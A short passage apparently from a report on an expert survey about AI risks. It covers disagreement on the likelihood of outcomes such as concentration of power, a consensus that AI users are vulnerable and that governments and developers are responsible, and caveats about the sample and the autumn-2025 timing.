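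Experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as concentration of power. For that risk, the 95% confidence interval around the average ran from 12% to 25%, and individual answers would have varied more. When all participants chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included concentration of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%, so no risk came close to being chosen by a majority.

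The experts agreed far more about who was exposed and who should act. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median. By that standard, they agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to concentrated power. For most risks, they held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible.

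The participants were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 80 people rated concentration of power and 66 rated inequality. They answered in autumn 2025, before most of the past year's progress, and might well answer differently today.
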